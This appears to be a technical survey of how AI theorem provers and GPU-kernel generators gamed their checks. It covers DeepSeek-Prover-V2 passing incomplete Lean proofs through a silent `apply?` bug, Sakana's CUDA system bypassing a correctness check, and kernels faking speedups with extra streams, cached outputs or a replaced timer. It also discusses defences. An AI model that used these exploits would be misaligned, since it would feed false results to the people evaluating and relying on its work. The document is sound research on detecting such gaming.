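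Proof search filters out false statements, but vacuous or overly easy ones are overrepresented among the problems it solves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has 80 faithful statements, 10 that are vacuous or too easy, and 10 that are false. A prover that solves 20% of the faithful statements and 90% of the easy ones will solve 16 and 9, and none of the false ones. The easy statements are 10% of the benchmark but 36% of the solved problems. If the prover solves only 1% of the faithful statements, as might happen with open problems, the easy ones make up about 92% of the solved problems.

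### What the audits found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five benchmarks in 13 published versions, about 10,000 problems counting overlapping versions separately. They wrote programs that inspect each statement after Lean has translated it. For each division, for example, a checker tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that the divisor is not zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other checkers search small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample, or try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions.

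The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which the paper describes 398 as mechanically certified. The table shows seven of the 13 versions.

| Version | Problems | All findings | Certified findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
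| miniF2F, corrected by Harmonic | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most findings are only warnings. The researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. The totals are also rough, because the paper reports 370 findings of all kinds for ProverBench in one place but 427 from just three kinds of warning in another.

The certified findings are better evidence, but half of them (199 of 398) arise because ProverBench problems often declare their own axioms. The checker flags every declared axiom, whether or not it is harmful. Some of these axioms are contradictory. One problem concerns a linear function *T* with *T*(1, 0) = 3, but under its axiom every linear function has this value at (1, 0), including the zero function. In the forum discussion, Eric Wieser derived "False" from it in one line. Thomas Zhu noted that other axioms just record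 part (a) of a problem for use in part (b). A harness that allows only Lean's three standard axioms would reject any proof that relies on these declarations, including legitimate proofs that need part (a).

Without the axioms, the rate of certified findings is about 2.5 per 100 problems in FormalMath, 2.8 in ProverBench and 1.3 in the original ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. These rates cover only flaws that simple programs can prove, so they leave out nearly all the statements that are weaker than intended.

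To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems with certified flaws, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. The theorem prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 0 to 3 solved problems, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from 0 to 2. The researchers also report that pass rates fell when they moved from ProofNet to ProofNet#, whose human editors had strengthened statements that were too weak. Unprovable statements lower scores and overly weak ones can raise them. These effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the individual statements are sound.

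Where that audit examined statements, a smaller one started from the proofs. At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu presented *ProofGate*, which combines four checks:

- an inspection of the axioms behind each proof
- a search for forbidden proof commands
- an attempt to refute the statement
- a score for how well the formal statement matches the original wording

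The axiom inspection covered 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`. All the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs also passed a stricter rule that excludes compiled code. The other 11 relied on compiled code, which does not make them wrong. A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

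The matching score, by contrast, marked 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from miniF2F's test half as misaligned with the original problem. The score compares numerical summaries of the two texts. This is crude because omitting "positive" hardly changes a sentence but can make a theorem vacuous. The rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts had found in another project, but methods with similar rates can flag different problems. The axiom results are much more reliable, but they concern only the proofs.

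Statements that a model writes for itself may be worse. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 proved statements meant to represent mathematical problems. An automatic check classed 73.6% as correct and non-trivial, but a manual review suggested that only about 43% captured the problem. For one problem with the answer 129, the formal statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The manual review covered only 45 examples and had one annotator. In the category that most affects the 43% estimate, all six reviewed statements were unfaithful, but a sample that small is compatible with as many as 39% of the statements in that category being faithful.

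### Three successes on flawed statements

The clearest case of a prover succeeding through a flawed statement is problem mathd_algebra_275 in miniF2F. It gives the equation

(11^(1/4))^(3*x* − 3) = 1/5

and asks for a proof that (11^(1/4))^(6*x* + 2) = 121/25. The intended solution squares the given equation and multiplies by 11². In the Lean version, however, 1/4 was a division of natural numbers and therefore 0. Since 11^0 is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the assumption became 1 = 1/5.

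Zhu reported on 1 May 2025 that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved this version with `exfalso`, a command that replaces the goal with "False", which can then be proved from contradictory assumptions. Kimina-Prover had not solved the problem, although its team's copy had the same flaw. Harmonic, a company that builds theorem provers, had already corrected the statement in its copy. Zhu submitted a correction to the Kimina team, which adopted it that day.

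A more prominent claim later in 2025 concerned one of the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős left, which volunteers have been stating in Lean. Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a proof for number 124 without human help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, citing a December 2025 account by Boris Alexeev, write that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle's proof therefore settles only the weaker statement.

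The third case is a competition, and the evidence for it is weak. On 2 July 2026 the security firm zkSecurity launched a website where people compete to write the smallest zero-knowledge circuit for a given task. Such a circuit is a list of equations that lets one party prove the result of a computation without revealing its inputs. Each entry must include a Lean proof that the circuit is sound, meaning that any values satisfying the equations also meet the specification, and complete, meaning that the equations have a solution for every permitted input (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026, *zk.golf*). The organisers check the proofs with Comparator and score each entry by its total number of variables and equations.

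The organisers had thought about vacuous truth. They point out that soundness alone would reward a circuit with the single equation 1 = 0, because it has no solutions and so can never produce a wrong one. Completeness rules this circuit out. But both properties begin with assumptions about the input:

- Soundness: if the assumptions hold and the equations hold, then the result is correct.
- Completeness: if the assumptions hold, then the equations have a solution.

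If the assumptions can never hold, both are true of every circuit, including an empty one that costs nothing.

A short, unsigned news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, reports that the firm QED Audit took over the leaderboard in roughly this way, by making the premise false everywhere. The item links to QED Audit's explanation but says that its own account of the details is uncertain. According to the launch post, zkSecurity writes the assumptions, so a competitor should not have been able to choose them. This was a specification failure if the organisers' own assumptions were contradictory, or a harness failure if an entry could supply or replace a premise.

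### Exploiting a flaw or proving what was asked

Zhu suspected that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had learned to recognise and exploit faulty statements during reinforcement learning. The proof of mathd_algebra_275 is consistent with that, but the prover could also have found the contradiction through ordinary simplification. Zhu showed that a single simplification command exposes the contradiction and closes the problem, so any prover that starts by simplifying its assumptions will find it. Mathematicians routinely use the same method to prove that a case is impossible, and a good prover needs to use it too.

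Evidence from outside the proof could separate the explanations. One test is to give the prover the corrected statement and see whether it finds the intended argument. If it does, the flaw merely offered a shorter route. Another is to count how often the model looks for contradictions in problems with sound assumptions, before and after training. A rise would suggest that training had taught it to look for them. The reasoning a model writes before its proof may also help, for instance if the model notes that the assumptions are impossible and then uses them anyway.

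Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for such behaviour where a model has more freedom. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean, choosing the axioms as well as writing the proofs. This meant they could pick axioms that made the conclusion easy to prove. The researchers compared this approach with a two-stage procedure that separates the translation from the proof. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming when the models did both tasks together. This is evidence against a general tendency to cheat in those two models on short logic problems, but it doesn't show what a prover learns from many rounds of training on faulty statements.

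Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the word "exploit" for Erdős 124, which may be too strong, because a prover that receives only a formal statement has nothing to compare it with. If the news item is right, QED Audit's entry was deliberate exploitation, because its makers knew what the competition was for.

### Testing the remedies

Researchers can test a statement before they give it to a prover. Most statements have the form "for every *x*, if *A*(*x*) then *C*(*x*)", where *A* stands for the assumptions and *C* for the conclusion. Proving the negation, that some *x* satisfies *A* but not *C*, shows that the statement is false. This test cannot detect a vacuous statement, which is true only because no *x* satisfies *A*. To detect that flaw, researchers have to prove that *A* is impossible. A single example that satisfies *A* shows that the statement is not vacuous.

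| Statement | Can one prove the negation? | Can one derive a contradiction from the assumptions? | Does an example satisfy the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vacuous | No | Yes | No |
| True but too easy | No | No | Yes |
| True and as intended | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows are the same. No test of this kind can distinguish a statement that is too easy from a good one, because the difference depends on what somebody meant the statement to say. The first two rows are also less reliable in practice than they look, since a failed search may only mean that the search was too weak.

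These tests would catch some of the known flaws but not all of them. The number 2 refutes the statement about *M* and *N*, and a search for contradictions would have caught mathd_algebra_275 with one command. If the reported flaw in the zkSecurity competition was a contradictory premise, requiring an example input that satisfied all the premises would have exposed it. But a weaker version of an Erdős problem would pass every test. The tests also have to be run on the right statements. Rute noted that the first DeepSeek-Prover paper had screened its machine-translated statements for falsity and contradiction, and was surprised that the company's own benchmark still contained such errors.

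Language models can compare a formal statement with the original text, which simple checkers cannot do. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 labelled problems, asking two models from late 2025 about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its error reports were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its reports correct. The models did best with missing conditions and wrong definitions, and worst with mistranslated logic. They can flag suspicious statements for reviewers, but a person still has to read each one.

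Expert review is the only remedy that directly checks whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning, but experts miss errors too. The DeepSeek and Kimina teams missed the flaw in mathd_algebra_275. A revised edition of miniF2F that followed a detailed human audit still has eight certified findings in each of its two versions. Corrections also spread slowly. Rute complained that researchers avoided Harmonic's corrected miniF2F because it split the problems differently between training and testing, so a known error could stay in use.

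Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed a public "challenge file" for each famous open problem, containing a formal statement that everybody could inspect before anyone claimed a proof. Comparator needs such a trusted statement anyway. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow observed that this is practical for a well-known conjecture but much harder for an obscure lemma in a new paper, where a referee may be the only person comparing the formal statement with the original. Elliot Glazer thought that the formal Riemann Hypothesis had already received thorough scrutiny. Many other problems need definitions that mathlib lacks, and a reviewer has to trust those definitions as well as the final statement. Joseph Myers counted more than 4,000 lines of supporting code in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean.

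Some errors are easy to prevent. Lean can silently create a new variable when a statement uses an undeclared name. In one ProverBench problem, this made the *z* in the conclusion unrelated to the number *z* defined inside an assumption, so the theorem was false. With this feature turned off, Lean reports an error instead. To handle undefined expressions, Myers adds the assumption that the divisor isn't zero whenever an assumption contains a division. If the conclusion contains one, the prover has to show that the divisor isn't zero, as a mathematician would on paper.

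Running a prover can expose flaws that all of these measures miss. Besides number 124, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Alexeev's work with Aristotle exposed a missing assumption in Erdős problem 56 and a wrong variable in problem 480, where the statement required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0. Such flaws are caught only if someone rereads the statement after a proof succeeds, and a short proof of a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to do so.

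## What theorem provers exploited during training and search

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of mathd_algebra_275 was valid, and the only fault was in the statement. The same project also published proofs that were missing their main argument, which Lean had accepted without reporting a problem. These proofs are the best publicly documented case of a prover gaining reward from a fault outside the formal statement.

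### How DeepSeek rewarded proofs

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, that can each write Lean code directly or reason in ordinary language first. DeepSeek trained the direct mode by expert iteration, in which the current model attempts unsolved problems and every proof that passes the check becomes training data for the next model. The reasoning mode also went through reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Early in training, an extra reward encouraged proofs that followed the model's own plan.

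One round therefore tested 8,192 proofs, enough for even a rare flaw to turn up. The training method, GRPO, compares each proof with the other 31 for the same problem. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A passing proof scores 1 if half the group passes, but √31, or about 5.6, if it is the only one that passes. If a false proof passes on a problem that the model cannot otherwise solve, training therefore reinforces it especially strongly.

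In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the paper's co-author Huajian Xin said that the previous version's harness had relied on Lean's warning messages to check proofs. Xin had left before the project ended but expected that V2 used the same method. If so, a proof passed when Lean 4.9.0 printed neither an error nor a warning about `sorry`.

### How Lean failed to report a gap

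The command `apply?` helps people search the library for lemmas that fit the current goal, and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Lean normally warns about this, and a finished proof should not contain `apply?`.

Thomas Zhu and others on the forum worked out why the warning was missing. It took two ingredients:

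1. The proof mentions an object whose universe level Lean cannot settle. Lean sorts types into levels to avoid paradoxes, and cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, exist at every level. A proof about whole numbers that takes a detour through cardinals can leave a level open, and Lean then refuses to store the theorem.
2. The proof also contains an unsuccessful `apply?`. The command marked its gap with an internal kind of `sorry` that Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. To spare users a flood of follow-up messages, Lean then stays silent about later problems in the same proof. But `apply?` had not reported an error in the first place.

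Lean dropped the theorem and printed neither the error nor the `sorry` warning. The build finished normally, and a harness that checked only the messages counted the proof as a pass. The front end had not passed the proof to the kernel, so the kernel had no chance to reject it.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed the checks DeepSeek could have used. Some of the stricter ones would also have missed the problem.

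| Check, in Lean 4.9.0 | Result on the false proofs |
|---|---|
| Building the file | No error and no `sorry` warning |
| Replaying stored proofs with lean4checker | No complaint, because Lean had stored no theorem |
| Printing the theorem's axioms | An error, because the theorem does not exist |
| Comparing the file with a reference statement | The required theorem is missing |

Printing the axioms exposed the `apply?` failure only by luck. While investigating, Zhu found a second bug, in Lean 4.19.0, that made this command report no axioms for a theorem containing `sorry`. The build did print an error in that version, whereas it printed none for the `apply?` failure. Forum members found the silent `apply?` failure in tests of Lean 4.12.0 and earlier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date it to versions before 4.20.0, which may refer to a later change in `apply?` itself.

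### How outsiders found the false proofs

The day after the forum discussion began, Wang Jingting tried the 7B model and noticed that both proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and otherwise established nothing of substance. The proofs were for problems from PutnamBench, a set of formalized problems from the Putnam competition for US and Canadian undergraduates. Rute added that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

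Forum members then checked the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. Auguste Poiroux ran them through his own tool under Lean 4.9.0 and found no problems. Pietro Monticone then pointed out that one of them contained `apply?`. Poiroux's tool relied on Lean's messages, as DeepSeek's harness apparently did, and both missed the proof. Deming Xu confirmed with a plain text search that no other file used the command.

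The affected theorem is that *n* non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least *n*. The gap was in the step that needed the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which is the only hard part of the problem.

SafeVerify compares a compiled proof with a reference file containing the required statement. A user called GasStationManager adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the proofs. It reported that the theorem was missing from this one file. All the other proofs passed, though one needed a computer with more memory.

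That makes three known false proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The evidence for one of the Putnam proofs is slightly weaker because Zhu could not run the printed version. Its indentation was wrong, perhaps from typesetting.

### The corrected scores

The paper reported that the 671B model had solved 49 of 658 problems on PutnamBench. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, checked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify and reported in June 2025 that they had passed. However, he had found that two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. After he sent DeepSeek corrected versions, the total fell to 47 of 657. The drop was due to specification failures, not to `apply?`.

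The bug affected a different claim by Ren and colleagues, that the 7B model solved 13 problems the 671B model could not, which brought the combined total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they attributed this to the smaller model's frequent use of lemmas about cardinal numbers and gave the two proofs in the appendix as examples. According to GasStationManager, the revised paper acknowledges that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

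The effect on miniF2F results was small. DeepSeek removed the false proof from its release and lowered its count of solved problems in one category of the validation half from 18 to 17. The main result, 88.9% on the test half, did not depend on that proof.

### Did the model learn the trick?

A proof with only one of the two ingredients earns no reward, because an unsuccessful `apply?` normally triggers the `sorry` warning and an unsettled universe level triggers an error. A model that had picked up `apply?` by imitating human code would have no reason to add cardinals to a problem about whole numbers. Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence. After reproducing the bug, he withdrew much of what he had written, because the 7B model had brought in cardinals "completely out of the blue". Xin had not seen `apply?` in any proof from the previous version. *LeanTree* (2025), which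 presents a proof-search tool, also suggests that the 7B model may have learned the trick and the 671B model had not.

The original PutnamBench scores point the same way. These are the numbers of problems solved with 1,024 attempts each, before any correction:

| Model | Writing code directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23 | 11 |
| 671B | 16 | 49 |

On this benchmark, reasoning before writing a proof tripled the large model's score but halved the small model's. It helped both models on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. When both models wrote proofs directly, the small one beat the large one on this benchmark but on none of the others with a comparable test. False passes would explain both the small model's drop with reasoning and its lead without it.

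The table also gives reason to doubt the paper's heading. DeepSeek trained the direct mode mainly by expert iteration, so the trick may have spread because false proofs passed the check and became training data. The 7B model also went through reinforcement learning, which selects outputs by the same check and could have made the trick more common.

Rute raised the main objection, that a model which had learned this trick could have "solved" almost everything, yet only one miniF2F proof used it. Leni Aniva replied that training may not have gone on long enough. Another explanation is that the trick brings no extra reward where valid proofs are common. DeepSeek's models could solve most of miniF2F with valid proofs, so the trick's rarity there is weak evidence of what they did on harder problems.

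The 671B model's role is less clear, but the false miniF2F proof most likely came from a 7B prover. The revised paper says that the behavior was absent from the 671B model's outputs. GasStationManager questioned this because the false proof had counted towards a table of that model's results. But the table's caption says that DeepSeek collected the validation results throughout training. Of the 222 problems solved, 220 came from this stage. That is 90.2% of the 244 problems, the same rate that the paper credits elsewhere to a general-purpose model that planned proofs and a 7B prover that filled in the steps.

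Selection probably reinforced the trick in the 7B model. The training logs could settle this by showing whether proofs with both ingredients became more common from one round to the next.

### Harness or checker

This was a harness failure under the sorting rule. Repairing Lean's front end would have stopped it, and so would running a script after the build to confirm that the required theorem existed. Both fixes are in the harness, and the proof kernel needed no change.

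The best argument for calling it a checker failure is that the checker is the component that decides whether a proof is accepted. DeepSeek's harness apparently never checked whether the proof kernel had accepted a proof. It relied on Lean as a whole running without errors, and Lean let a false theorem pass. Many people use Lean in the same way. Rute first described the bug on the forum as something close to a soundness bug, but dropped that description when Patrick Massot objected that the term refers only to the proof kernel.

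Massot's distinction matters in practice because a soundness bug lets a false theorem into Lean's memory, where other proofs can build on it. Here, any later proof that cited the theorem would have failed because Lean had no theorem stored under that name. The error could corrupt a score or a training run, but it could not spread to other theorems.

### False passes in a tree search

More than a year later, the 7B model was still producing false passes. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, left the model's parameters fixed and searched for proofs with a tree of plans. At each step a model proposes four ways to continue the current plan, then writes several complete proofs for each. A branch's reward is the fraction of its proofs that pass the check, plus a rating between 0 and 1 from a model acting as critic. To decide where to continue, the search picks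 the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + √2 · √(ln *M* / *N*),

where *Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *N* is the number of visits to it and *M* is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

After the search, Vamshi and Yang printed the axioms of every accepted proof and discarded those that depended on `sorry`. These are the results for the 7B model on 659 PutnamBench problems:

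| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Depended on `sorry` | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling the budget for independent attempts added one proof that survived the audit and four false ones, as expected from repeated sampling on hard problems. The tree search still found more proofs that survived the audit, but at both budgets more than 40% of its accepted proofs were false.

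The search procedure may have caused the extra false passes, because a false pass raised its branch's reward and made the search more likely to return there. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the extra passes to the search, and each row comes from a single run. Comparing the rate of false passes per attempt early and late in the search would test this explanation.

The paper attributes the false passes to the Lean 4.9.0 bug, but this is doubtful. That bug stores no theorem, whereas the audit found stored theorems with `sorry` among their axioms. The paper's example also contains no cardinals. It tries several legitimate proof methods and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The experiments used Lean 4.15.0, and a forum member had already shown that this version stores such a proof with a visible `sorry`. A simpler explanation is that the harness searched the source text for the word "sorry",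 which `apply?` does not contain. This would also be a harness failure, but a cruder one, and repairing Lean's front end could not have prevented it.

The audit that the paper calls "kernel-level" prints a theorem's axioms. This does not check the proof again, but it is enough to find `sorry` in this version of Lean.

The audit found that no accepted proof from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover, depended on `sorry` on any of four benchmarks. In May 2025, the Kimina developers' own checking server flagged one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as incomplete. If they trained their prover against such a check, the trick would have earned no reward. That would be consistent with DeepSeek's model having learned the trick from its reward, although the models differ in many other ways.

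### Other loopholes and the filters against them

Provers have other ways to pass without a proper proof, though there is less evidence that they use them. A file can declare the desired result, or even "False", as an axiom and then cite it. Rute mentioned on the forum that Graph2Tac, an earlier prover he had worked on, had benefited from an axiom of "False" that its developers had not thought to check for. Checking proofs against a fixed list of allowed axioms stops this.

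The same list excludes `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and trusts the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs, and a feature that lets users replace a function's compiled code, have made it possible to prove "False" this way. The ban also excludes proofs of true statements, so SafeVerify rejects a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 if it uses `native_decide`.

So far, only a human has demonstrated cheating by redefining notation. Xu showed on the forum that a file could change the meaning of the square-root symbol before the theorem, so that a false equation about √2 became true. Lean listed no suspicious axioms. SafeVerify caught the change because it compares the translated statements, which differed. The risk is greatest for provers that are allowed to write their own definitions and lemmas above the theorem.

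None of these filters helps when the reference statement is faulty. According to Rute, DeepSeek's revised paper reports that the model exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from CombiBench. The problem appears to be one that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe. Its formal statement assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a certain repeating word. This range included 0, which is a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged.

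Developers have tightened their checks in different ways:

- *LeanTree* bans `apply?` unless the user allows it. This blocks the known trick but not another command that leaves a gap.
- *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines informal reasoning with Lean, keeps the theorem statement fixed. Its list of failures includes forbidden words, a changed statement and rejection by SafeVerify.
- Vamshi and Yang audited axioms only after the search, so false passes still counted as rewards while it was running.

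GasStationManager recommended using the strictest available check during training, even if it is slower, because a later audit cannot undo what a model has learned. The prover also must not be able to tamper with the check. When Aniva proposed a Lean setting that would forbid new axioms, Mario Carneiro pointed out that a model could learn to switch it off. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Comparator but say that it doesn't address the `apply?` bug. That seems too pessimistic, since any tool that looks for the required theorem in the finished file should detect that it is missing.

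These cases are a poor guide to how often provers find loopholes. Outsiders can inspect only the proofs that laboratories release, usually one per solved problem. DeepSeek had sent its PutnamBench proofs to Tsoukalas but had not published them when the false ones were discovered, and forum members could examine two of them only because the paper had chosen them as examples of a new skill. Laboratories also seldom publish the attempts that their filters reject, so the public would not know about a trick that a model tried thousands of times without success.

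## What GPU kernel generators exploited

GPU code has to be both correct and fast, and both are easier to misjudge than the validity of a proof. The checker tests correctness on only a sample of inputs. The harness measures speed, so code that interferes with the measurement can score better without doing its work any faster.

### What a few random tests can miss

Suppose a GPU kernel gives a wrong output on a share *p* of the inputs that the test can draw. If the draws are independent, the kernel passes *n* tests with probability

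(1 − *p*)^*n*.

KernelBench uses five tests. A kernel that is wrong on one input in 20 therefore passes with probability 0.95^5, or 77%.

| Share of inputs with a wrong output | Chance of passing 5 tests | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3% | practically zero |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 90% |

A system that submits many kernels can get even very bad code past a few tests. If it submits 100 different kernels, each wrong on half of the inputs, the chance that at least one passes five tests is about 96%. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a model to write fast GPU code, required agreement on 1,000 random inputs because five had proved insufficient.

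More tests help only if they are likely to draw the inputs that trigger an error. One KernelBench input can contain millions of numbers, so an error that affects numbers of ordinary size shows up at once. But KernelBench draws most of its numbers from a normal distribution, which almost never produces large values. If a kernel goes wrong only on numbers above 7 or below −7, five tests with matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries draw about 84 million numbers but have only about a 0.02% chance of triggering the error. A single matrix of that size drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, would contain about 15,000 such numbers. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added this distribution and several others to KernelBench as options, but the normal distribution remains the default. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* instead scores code on tasks that the agent never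 sees.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. Its language models translate PyTorch programs into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU code, and an evolutionary search then combines and improves the fastest versions. The company claimed that the resulting code ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

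Sakana already knew that the system could cheat and had discarded some early results because the generated code reused the results of an earlier PyTorch run, but some false results remained. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels noticed that the system had bypassed the correctness check.

In a correction issued by 24 February and quoted by Halfacree, Sakana said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said that it had made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, quotes Ha's new estimate that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100%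 level", which means code at most twice as fast.

The correction does not explain the memory exploit, but the exploit resembles a pattern the Stanford lab has seen in KernelBench submissions, in which a kernel does nothing and the harness finds the reference program's answer still in memory. METR suspected the same harness failure in its own results.

In September, Sakana researchers examined the flawed tasks in a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their search on 200 KernelBench tasks produced an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49x, which is within Ha's range. Some of the kernels on the flawed tasks had false speedups of 50x to 120x, and three false speedups of 100x among 200 tasks would be enough to raise the average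 by about 1.5. However, the drop may overstate the cheating, because excluding a task also removes any real gains on it.

The search in this paper can carry a trick over from one kernel to later ones without changing the models' parameters. Each prompt shows the model up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A fake kernel that passed would appear last, as the best example. Lange and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under several input settings and initial states and measures its running time in more than one way. The original tasks used only one input configuration.

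### Falling back to the reference program

The simplest way to pass is to use the code that already works. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, saw this when they trained models by reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. A kernel that failed the check earned nothing, and one that passed earned

0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch program) / (running time of the kernel).

Copying the PyTorch program gives a speedup of 1 and a reward of 1.3. A kernel the model actually wrote that takes twice as long as PyTorch gets 0.8. Copying therefore earns a model more reward until it can write code about as fast as PyTorch's.

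In early experiments, a model with seven billion parameters often copied the reference program or defined its solution as an extension of the reference, so that it inherited the working code. It also wrote faulty CUDA code that fell back to PyTorch when it failed.

Baronio and colleagues explain that training reinforced this because, as in DeepSeek's training, an answer counts for most when it is the only one in its group to pass. In Kevin's groups of 16, a copied answer that was the only one to pass could get a normalised score of √15, or about 3.9. The researchers therefore switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which could earn some reward legitimately.

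The stronger model found a milder shortcut. On tasks that combine several operations, it rewrote only those that need little compute and left the heavier ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. They also banned the commands that allow a fallback and the word `pass`, which had appeared in the answers that inherited the reference. These rules are crude and can reject legitimate code that contains a banned word, but they are easy to apply and leave the model little room to fall back.

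Kevin's prompt specified raw CUDA code and forbade most of PyTorch's neural network library, so a copied program did not meet the task description. This was a checker failure, because the checker compared only outputs and accepted the program.

Baronio and colleagues also found the memory failure in KernelBench's harness, where a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already in memory. They fixed this by running the new kernel first. They do not report how often any of these failures occurred.

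### Work outside the measured time

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench's timer puts a start mark and a stop mark in the default stream and measures the time between them. If a kernel sends its computation to a second stream, there is no work between the marks, and the GPU reaches the stop mark almost immediately. The computation still finishes before the harness compares the outputs, so the answer is correct but the measured time is too short.

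During training, the model in CUDA-L1 discovered that it could inflate its measured speedup by using extra streams. It did this in 82 of 250 implementations, which produced a reported 18-fold speedup. Li and colleagues found that the speedup was entirely artificial, and they add that detecting such cases often takes careful human inspection.

A false speedup of this kind can also make training penalise correct kernels. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers in a group are correct kernels as fast as PyTorch, which each receive a reward of 1.3 under Kevin's formula, and the other is a fake with a speedup of 100, which receives 100.3. After normalisation, the fake scores about 3.9 and each correct kernel scores −0.26, so training makes the correct kernels less likely.

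Other code skips the work in the timed runs by returning a stored result. Some kernels identified repeated inputs by their memory address, so new numbers at the same address would have produced an outdated answer that nobody checked. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs to a new address before each run, which makes the stored result useless. Agents working on the benchmark also returned objects that looked like finished results but were computed only when the harness compared them, after the timer had stopped. The harness now accepts only ordinary, fully computed outputs.

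The most direct method is to replace the function that reports elapsed time, as some of the agents' code did. This is possible because Python lets a program redefine functions while it runs. SOL-ExecBench checks before and after each run that the critical functions are still the original ones.

Some of these cases could happen by accident. In one, a kernel used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. The recording was made on a separate stream, which the kernel's library was not set to use. The first run computed the right answer, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did nothing. A human programmer could make the same mistake without noticing and get the same benchmark score, though SOL-ExecBench describes it as a sophisticated exploit.

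These are all harness failures, because better timing and isolation would stop them without changing the task or how outputs are compared. Such defences can also restrict legitimate code. For example, SOL-ExecBench forbids extra streams, which legitimate code can use to run independent steps at the same time.

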